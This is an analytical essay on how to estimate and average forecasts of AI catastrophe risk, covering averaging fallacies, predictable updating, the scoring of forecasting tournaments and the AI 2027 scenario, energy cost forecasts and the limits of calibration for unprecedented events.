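The argument to moderation is the fallacy of concluding that the truth must lie between two positions just because they are opposed. The midpoint can change with the choice of speakers, even when there is no new evidence about AI. If a conference invites Yann LeCun, at 0%, and Geoffrey Hinton, at about 50%, the midpoint is about 25%. If it replaces LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who is close to 100%, the midpoint is about 75%.

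The same thing happens to the running example when a third person joins and gives a number without offering any evidence.

| Forecasts | Halfway between the lowest and highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 25% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.1%, 25%, 99% | 49.6% | 41.4% | 24.3% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 25%, one in a million | 12.5% | 8.4% | 0.07% | 0.1% |

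The newcomer's 99% forecast raises the arithmetic mean by about 29 percentage points and multiplies the geometric mean of odds by more than 13. Anyone who had chosen 12.6% because it seemed balanced would now have to call 41% or 50% balanced, and accept that the first two forecasts, neither above 25%, were both far too low.

Averaging isn't always an example of this fallacy. If the newcomer is a careful forecaster who has studied the question, her 99% is evidence that the facts look alarming to her, and the average should rise. The fallacy is to count her number merely because she stated it. An outsider who uses an average has to be able to explain why each forecast deserves its weight, and wanting to represent both sides isn't a good enough reason.

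### Changes of mind that can be predicted

People often keep a moderate forecast while they wait for better evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a problem with this in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). Many people expect to become more worried as AI systems become more capable. If they expect such systems to arrive, and think the worry would then be reasonable, their forecast should already reflect some of it.

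The rule follows from the arithmetic of probability. A forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one might reasonably hold later, each weighted by the chance of holding it. Suppose Jonas puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. He thinks there is a 40% chance that by 2030 AI systems will carry out most AI research, in which case he would raise his forecast to 15%. Otherwise he would lower it to 1%. The weighted average is

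0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.6%

Jonas can't consistently hold all these views. He could raise his forecast to 6.6% now, decide that automated research is less likely than he thought, or decide that 15% would be an overreaction.

Under the rule, he can predict the direction of his next change, so long as the changes he expects average out to zero. At 6.6%, he would expect his forecast to fall more often than it rose, because he thinks the quieter future is more likely, but the falls would be smaller than the rises. He also doesn't have to adopt a fear that he expects to feel but wouldn't endorse. If he knows that he tends to panic after watching an impressive demonstration, he should plan to discount the panic.

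In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to above 10%. He says that seeing capable systems made the danger feel more real to him, although he had long expected such systems in theory.

In the running example, the sceptics' median forecast was 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If a sceptic believes that and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, she can put it no higher than 0.11% in the case where such AI arrives. If she suspects that she would say 5% once it existed, and would be right to, her forecast today should be at least 4.5%. Some sceptics may accept the 0.11% figure because they think AI could surpass people and still take centuries to displace them. Others may forecast 0.1% only because the technology doesn't exist yet.

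### A forecast cut from 37.5% to 3.38%

The writer Liam Robins documented how his own forecast became too moderate. In June 2025 he worked through eleven claims that Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates*, considers the possible reasons for rejecting AI doom. They include the claims that human-level AI isn't coming soon and that intelligence makes a system morally good. Robins gave each claim a probability and combined them. In the first version of his post, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), the result was 30.63% before adjustments, which he soon revised to 37.5%.

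This seemed far too high to him, so he reduced it with what he called Bayes factors.

| Reason for lowering the forecast | Factor |
|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of humanity's end had all failed | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters gave much lower numbers | 0.2 |
| AI developers and senior officials acted as if the risk were small | 0.6 |

Together the factors come to 0.09, which turns 37.5% into 3.38%.

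Robins, however, multiplied probabilities by his Bayes factors, which should multiply odds. Applied to odds, the same three factors would have given 5.1%. A reader pointed out that Robins's method kept the result from exceeding 9%, whatever the eleven claims implied, because even a starting figure of 100% would have become 9%. The reader also suspected that Robins might have chosen other factors if the analysis had come out differently. Robins denied setting out to confirm his opinion but acknowledged that he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he started.

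The factors probably also overlap, and multiplying them is right only if each adds new information. Superforecasters often base low estimates on humanity's long record of survival, so the first two factors partly reflect the same evidence.

Robins called the earlier method completely wrong in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026). His starting figure had risen to 42.22%, and he kept only the adjustment for superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He took an arithmetic mean of the two figures, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' estimate, and got 17.42%. Applying the old factors to 42.22% would have given 3.8%, so almost all of the increase came from the change of method.

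He admits that his new method still leaves a large choice open. Applying the same 60% weight to log odds would have given 4.9%, and he describes the weight as largely arbitrary.

### Which of those discounts could be justified

Each discount is justified only if there is reason to think its evidence is more likely in a safe future than in a catastrophic one. Robins's later view undermines the discount for the behaviour of AI developers. He now thinks that many of them see the danger and continue because they consider the benefits worth it, or because no company can stop alone. If they would behave much the same whether or not catastrophe was coming, their behaviour is weak evidence either way, and the factor should be close to 1. A reader who works in government had already advised him to drop the discount for officials' silence, because he was overestimating how much officials know about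 new risks.

The failed prophecies deserve some weight, though less than they might seem to. Robins dropped them partly because most came from people with no expertise in what they were warning about, whereas leading researchers are among those who warn about AI. He also argues that nobody would have survived to record an earlier extinction, so a history without one was guaranteed. But this second argument doesn't cover smaller disasters. Many people would have survived a war or epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity, so the rarity of such events is evidence. Another reader argued from the historical distribution of deaths in wars and epidemics that extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than a disaster of that size. This could support a discount to the starting estimate for anyone who thinks an AI would have to kill by similar means and who hasn't already used the historical record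 in that estimate.

Deferring to superforecasters can justify a discount, since they may have better judgment. In 2025 Robins took 0.12% as the superforecasters' view, but that was the final median of the sceptics in the 2023 project, whom the Forecasting Research Institute had picked for their scepticism. Another panel would have supported a smaller discount.

### Overconfidence and long arguments

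Some estimates need to be lowered. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Baruch Fischhoff contrasts the political experts Philip Tetlock studied, whose confidence readers should discount, with the weather forecasters Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied, who knew how much they knew. We can tell the two kinds of expert apart only if experts state their confidence explicitly and someone checks it against events.

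People are especially prone to overconfidence about long arguments. In Shapira's framework, someone who believes in doom must reject all eleven claims. If the claims were independent and a person rejected each with the same confidence, the chance of doom would vary greatly with that confidence.

| Confidence in rejecting each claim | Chance that all eleven are false |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 57% |
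| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.05% |

Few people can tell whether they are 90% or 95% sure that an argument fails, yet the difference nearly doubles the result. Choosing a moderate probability at each step doesn't solve the problem, as the last row shows. Someone who answers 50% eleven times ends up at about 0.05%, half the sceptics' forecast of 0.1%. If the same case had been divided into two steps, answering 50% to each would have given 25%. The claims also aren't independent, since someone who is wrong about one may be wrong about several for the same reason.

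### When to shrink an estimate, and toward what

A forecaster's record can show how much to shrink her forecasts. Suppose half of the events in her field happen, but events she gives a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, and events she gives a 10% chance happen 25% of the time. Her odds of 9 to 1 should have been 3 to 1, so she overstates her evidence by a factor of two in log odds.

Suppose she makes the same mistake in a field where only 10% of events happen, and forecasts 60%. Halving the forecast's log-odds distance from 10% gives 29%. Halving its distance from 50% instead would give 55%, leaving most of her overconfidence in place. Shrinking toward 10% can also raise a forecast. If she forecasts 1% in the same field, it should become 3.2%.

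For AI, the difficulty is choosing the base rate. Alexander imagines someone arguing that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and that none has killed everyone. He answers that a more intelligent successor has replaced an earlier human species about a dozen times, and that the earlier species died out each time. Neither count is very reliable, because it isn't obvious what qualifies as a major invention, and no earlier species built its successor. But if we accept both counts and add one to the extinctions and two to the total, as in the earlier loan example, the base rates of extinction are about 1% and 93%.

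Robins's original 37.5% could shrink toward the record of inventions or the record of new species. Halving the log-odds distance gives 7% in the first case and 74% in the second. Both adjustments are equally humble, but the first makes him a moderate sceptic and the second puts him well above Hinton. A forecaster who shrinks toward the record of inventions therefore has to argue that AI is more like the steam engine than like a new species.

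Alexander's essay replied to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

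He also rejects the idea that listing many possible outcomes makes each one unlikely. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and we could list a hundred possibilities, of which "they kill everyone" is only one. That doesn't make its chance 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and we could have divided them up differently.

Cowen's better argument in the same passage is that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments by which a society copes with change, so people who reason about the future for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism. If so, forecasters should lower probabilities that they based on detailed stories of disaster, but Cowen doesn't say by how much, and Alexander complains that Cowen never gives a probability.

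In a 2025 post, Robins drew a more even-handed conclusion from the same uncertainty. He thought our poor record of predicting technology counts against forecasts below 1% as well as those above 99%. Even this isn't neutral, because giving at least 1% to each of a hundred poorly understood disasters that couldn't happen together would leave no probability for survival. A forecast below 1% may be overconfident, but showing that requires an argument about the particular risk. The same is true of Alexander's own forecast of 33%.

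## How accurate have forecasts about AI and other technologies been?

Charges of false moderation or overconfidence are easier to judge on questions whose answers are known. The people who estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts for the next few years, on subjects including AI test scores, clean energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

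### The tournament's questions about AI

Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

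| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

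In all six cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect more of it, so the experts' better results on AI are weaker evidence of special insight than they seem. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

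### Would an average of the two groups have done better?

We can pool the two groups' forecasts on the four AI questions and score the results, treating each question as a yes-or-no question whose answer was yes. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.819 | 2.60 |
| Domain experts | 0.584 | 1.55 |
| Random pick of the two (average) | 0.701 | 2.07 |
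| Arithmetic mean | 0.695 | 1.94 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.718 | 2.05 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both averages scored better than the superforecasters and worse than the experts. This was all but guaranteed, because the experts gave the higher probability on every question and every answer was yes. The arithmetic mean had a barely better Brier score than picking one of the two forecasts at random. The geometric mean of odds scored worse than a random pick, because it stays closer to the lower of two small probabilities.

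When we score only events that happened, the highest forecast always scores best. Someone who had answered 50% to everything would have easily beaten both groups, but 99% would have done better still, so this result doesn't support answering 50%. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On each of those, the Brier score penalizes an answer of 50% by 0.25 and an answer of 2% by 0.0004.

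On the hydrogen question, the two groups forecast prices of $4.50 and $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The average of their forecasts, $4.00, was further from the actual price than the superforecasters' $4.50. No weighted average could have reached the actual price, because it lay outside the range between the two forecasts. The same is true of carbon capture.

Averaging helped much more across the whole tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median forecast was more accurate than those of roughly five-sixths of participants.

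Even so, the medians did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. There was only weak evidence that they beat a rule that assumed no change, and individual forecasters beat neither rule. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It is therefore useful to check the trend before averaging opinions about such a quantity. Human extinction has no trend to extend, and assuming no change adds nothing to the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

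### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, before most people had used a language model. A later survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found it through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were unusually bullish, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

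| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
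| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were much closer to the outcomes than the tournament's, although they looked only about a year ahead. Their largest error on AI itself was to underestimate revenue by almost half. The forecasters started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion. Compromising with a more sceptical group would have made their revenue forecast worse.

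Averaging worked very well in their forecast for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% too low. People who answered afterwards made slightly too much of the news, and their median was about 10% too high. The errors were in opposite directions, and the median of everyone's answers was almost exactly right.

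Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later. The two camps were about equally accurate on the benchmarks overall, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so a year of results gave no reason to prefer either camp. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that the scores measure what matters.

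The respondents did worse on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' mean Brier score was 0.26, about the same as if they had forecast 50% on every question. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new biological threats, but OpenAI's higher rating also applied if a model gave enough help to a person with basic training.

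### The institute's expert panel

FRI has surveyed its LEAP panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year since summer 2025. Most of the panel's forecasts haven't resolved, but the early evidence resembles the tournament's results. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI says recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

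The median also hides wide disagreement among forecasters. One question asks for the best score that AI will reach by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. If that quarter turns out to be right, the median forecasts will have been too low even though part of the panel had the correct answer. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on such questions and what those people believe about other subjects.

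*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variation. If we average the experts' full probability distributions, a method called the linear pool, the variance of the result is the average expert's variance plus the variance between the experts' means. When the two parts are equal, the pooled forecast has twice the variance of a typical expert's, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large.

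The panel's eighth survey, which the institute described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was the first to repeat a question from the opening round. Repeated questions should eventually show whether the panel corrects its errors or keeps erring in the same direction.

### Grading a fast scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, had written a similar account of the years up to 2026 before he joined OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier account could pass for a slightly garbled history of the period. That is impressive for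 a forecast of rapid progress, though people are more likely to remember old predictions that came true than ones that didn't.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored the quantitative predictions in its own scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. By early 2026, overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months.

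The individual predictions in *AI 2027* had mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, not by June as predicted.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph that the group had published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates.

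The overall grade depends on how the group averages its results. It sorted 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taking all 15 predictions together gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The group sensibly didn't want one subject to count for nearly half of the total.

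The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% and used 75% as a working figure. Part of the change may come from the method, because the group had dropped its older predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, with a large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the net effect is unclear. The scenario's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. As far as the group could tell, the scenario was also wrong to expect China to have merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

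A scenario that runs ahead of events isn't necessarily a bad forecast. Alexander described *AI 2027* as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team thought progress would probably be slower than the scenario showed.

### The newest gradings disagree

By November 2026, the group worried that *AI 2027* had underestimated how quickly AI would speed up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind the scenario. The group also brought forward its forecasts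 of when AI could replace human researchers.

The writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he found that the tasks AI could complete there were much shorter than *AI 2027* and METR's benchmark results would imply. The length of the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

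The two accounts could both be right, because they are partly about different things. METR estimated the overall speed of progress at Anthropic, while Naam looked at the length of tasks at OpenAI and Google and used little Anthropic data because the company hadn't released enough detail. Averaging "five months ahead" with "well behind" would put the scenario on schedule, which neither set of data supports.

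### Slow forecasts, a fast scenario and the point between them

The tournament's forecasts were too slow and those in *AI 2027* were mostly too fast, but they can't be averaged directly because they answer different questions. A rough test is to average the scenario's forecast with a slower one for the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* forecast 85% and the actual score was 74.5%, an error of 10.5 points. A forecast of no change from 72% would have been off by 2.5 points, and the midpoint of the two, 78.5%, by 4 points. The midpoint was therefore more accurate than the scenario but less accurate than the forecast of no change. On revenue, the scenario was already slightly too low, so averaging it with any slower forecast would have made it worse.

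The overall pace gives a similar test. The midpoint between the scenario and no progress at all is a pace of 50%.

| Grading of the scenario | Actual pace | Error of *AI 2027* | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% | 35 points | 15 points |
| August 2026, working figure | 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
| August 2026, top of the range | 90% | 10 points | 40 points |

The midpoint is clearly closer than *AI 2027* to the February figure, equally close to the August working figure, and clearly further from the top of the range. The result depends just as much on the choice of slow forecast. If the slow forecaster had expected half the scenario's pace, the midpoint with *AI 2027* would have been 75%, exactly the August figure. We could make the midpoint look right for almost any outcome by choosing the slow forecaster afterwards.

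### Forecasts of energy costs

Forecasts about older technologies can be checked against more results. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts' forecasts of energy technology costs and forecasts from a formula that extends past costs. They compared forecasts made in various past years for six technologies with actual costs in 2019.

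The formulas were of two kinds. One, known as Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ᵈ

Here *r* is the learning rate and *d* is the number of doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 51% of its starting level and five cut it to 33%. A forecaster who gets the learning rate right but expects three doublings when there are five will predict a cost 56% too high.

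The formulas' median forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and those costs fell within the formulas' ranges more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, markets and social pressures changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the formulas' would have helped little, because both were mostly wrong in the same direction.

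The experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the formulas did, which is worrying because the experts' past forecasts had been less accurate. The problem extends beyond energy. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident about technology, with the true value too often outside the range they gave.

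Asking experts about a technology's characteristics may work better than asking them to forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be customised for each site. Researchers then use the ratings to estimate a learning rate from similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A similar method might help with AI, where a researcher may know which obstacles remain but be unable to turn that knowledge into a probability.

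People have both underestimated and overestimated energy technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many recent projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries, but the tournament's hydrogen forecasts were far too optimistic. A forecaster who made every technology forecast more optimistic because of solar power would have made the hydrogen error worse. Hydrogen is also harder to forecast with a formula. According to *The structure of technological learning*, forecasts for the equipment that makes it can differ greatly even with the same learning rate, depending on whether experience in one region, or with one design, lowers costs in others.

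### Why four AI questions are little more than one test

Superforecasters gave four AI events an average chance of 9.7%, and all four happened. This counts against their forecasts, but less than it would if the events had been unrelated. The four were closely related because each depended on how capable language models became. Epoch AI also found that scores on its five benchmarks tended to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

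For example, a forecaster might think there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough in training AI. With the breakthrough, AI will pass four tests, and without it AI will pass none, so she rightly gives each test a 10% chance. There is a 90% chance that AI will fail all four and she will look sensible, and a 10% chance that it will pass all four and she will look badly overconfident. She is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the four results show only whether the breakthrough happened.

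If the tournament's four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the domain experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If instead any AI good enough for olympiad gold were certain to do well on the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The lower ratio is probably nearer the truth, since the same advances in language models helped with all four.

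This modest advantage applies only to forecasts of the speed of AI progress. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risk.

Related questions tell us less about a forecaster's general bias than the same number of independent questions would, just as experts with correlated evidence add less information than independent experts. The table applies the formula from Lichtendahl and colleagues to questions instead of experts, and shows how many independent questions would tell us as much as a set of related ones.

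| Correlation between errors | 4 questions are worth | 38 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The tournament's 38 questions provide more evidence than this table's lower rows suggest, because hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons have little to do with language models. This reasoning does not apply to the four AI questions, which are more closely related to each other. The energy study calls for the same caution because it covered a particular period and a set of correlated technologies, as co-author Laura Diaz Anadon says in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

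Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. In the 2025 survey, respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 77% of the 906 valid ranges did contain it, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce, but they covered only seven questions. The share was 58% for revenue and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. If AI companies had earned a few billion dollars more or less, dozens of respondents would have become right or wrong together.

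A single forecaster's list has the opposite weakness, since it usually contains few questions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about what AI will be able to do by the end of the year, and gives five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Even if the predictions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of the five 80% predictions come true 26% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time would still see at least four of the five come true 34% of the time. The predictions also aren't independent, because they all depend on how fast AI improves in one year.

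The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. These questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the software industry's share of the US economy, global temperatures and public health emergencies. Several depend on much more than language models' abilities, so they should be a broader test than another set of benchmark scores.

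## Can forecasts of unprecedented events be shown to be calibrated?

Even a broad set of resolved questions about AI and the economy leaves out human extinction, the event people disagree about most. Extinction has no frequency to compare with a forecast, but we can still work out how much evidence a calibration check would need if comparable events existed.

### How many events a check would need

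Suppose a series of independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance that the domain experts gave to extinction from AI by 2100. The chance that at least one of *n* events happens is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which first reaches 95% when *n* is 99. If none of 99 such events happened, 3% would look too high. Seeing one happen would prove much less, because even if the true chance were 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median, at least one of the 99 would still happen about a third of the time.

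| Chance of each event | Chance of at least one in 99 | Events needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | almost 100% | 11 |
| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 0.4% | 33% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2,995 |

Resolving the wide disagreement in the running example would take less data. Eleven comparable events, which is more than we have, would include at least one catastrophe 96% of the time if the concerned group were right, and 1% of the time if the sceptics were.

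The forecasts for 2100 will be tested by a single outcome. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics will have given that outcome a 99.9% probability and the concerned group 75%, which favours the sceptics by only 1.33 to 1. Someone who initially thought both groups equally likely to be right would end up 57% confident in the sceptics. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 250 to 1, but by then it would be too late to use that information.

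### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't object to such forecasts as research. But they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic.

An inductive estimate relies on past cases of the same kind, called a reference class. An insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, so a forecaster asked about Greece might have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried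 using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The estimate also depends heavily on which reference class is chosen. Scott Alexander's two classes gave base rates of about 1% and 93%.

A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the event would happen. Asteroid impacts are the best case. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if their estimates are right, we can't infer from them whether people would keep control of the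 system.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of the extinction forecasts ran from 0.25% to 12%. If a forecaster can't explain her number, a good record on other kinds of questions may not make up for it. We wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if she had an excellent record on elections, because skill at forecasting elections needn't carry over to forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have been tested on.

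### Could a record expose inflated estimates of small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no realistic track record would reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

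These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get easier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score, and if every question had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be. Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. Someone who gave 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance would look badly wrong after about 300 of them, because if 1% were right, at least one should have happened by then.

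A forecaster's track record can reveal inflated estimates if it covers many rare events, such as particular kinds of accident. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes is stronger, because skill at estimating the probability of accidents would still have to carry over to forecasts about AI.

They give several reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause among people who work on AI safety. Scoring rules may also contribute, because a proper rule rewards a forecaster for stating the mean of the probabilities she considers plausible. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, the mean is 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. The mean is the right number for a bet, but readers may mistake it for the level of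 risk she thinks is most likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside why forecasts might be too low. They argue that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI based on a high estimate.

### Decisions without stated probabilities

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger responds to doubts about such forecasts by saying that decision-makers rely on them anyway. A legislature that holds hearings on extinction from AI is assuming that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. When forecasts are written down as numbers, other people can say that they are much more or much less worried and explain what they think the forecasters missed. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar series for existential risk to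 track changes in opinion.

If a safeguard would fully prevent a catastrophe and costs 0.5% of the possible loss, a government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. Ministers must judge whether the risk is above 0.5% to make that decision, but they don't need to decide whether it is 0.01% or 0.1%.

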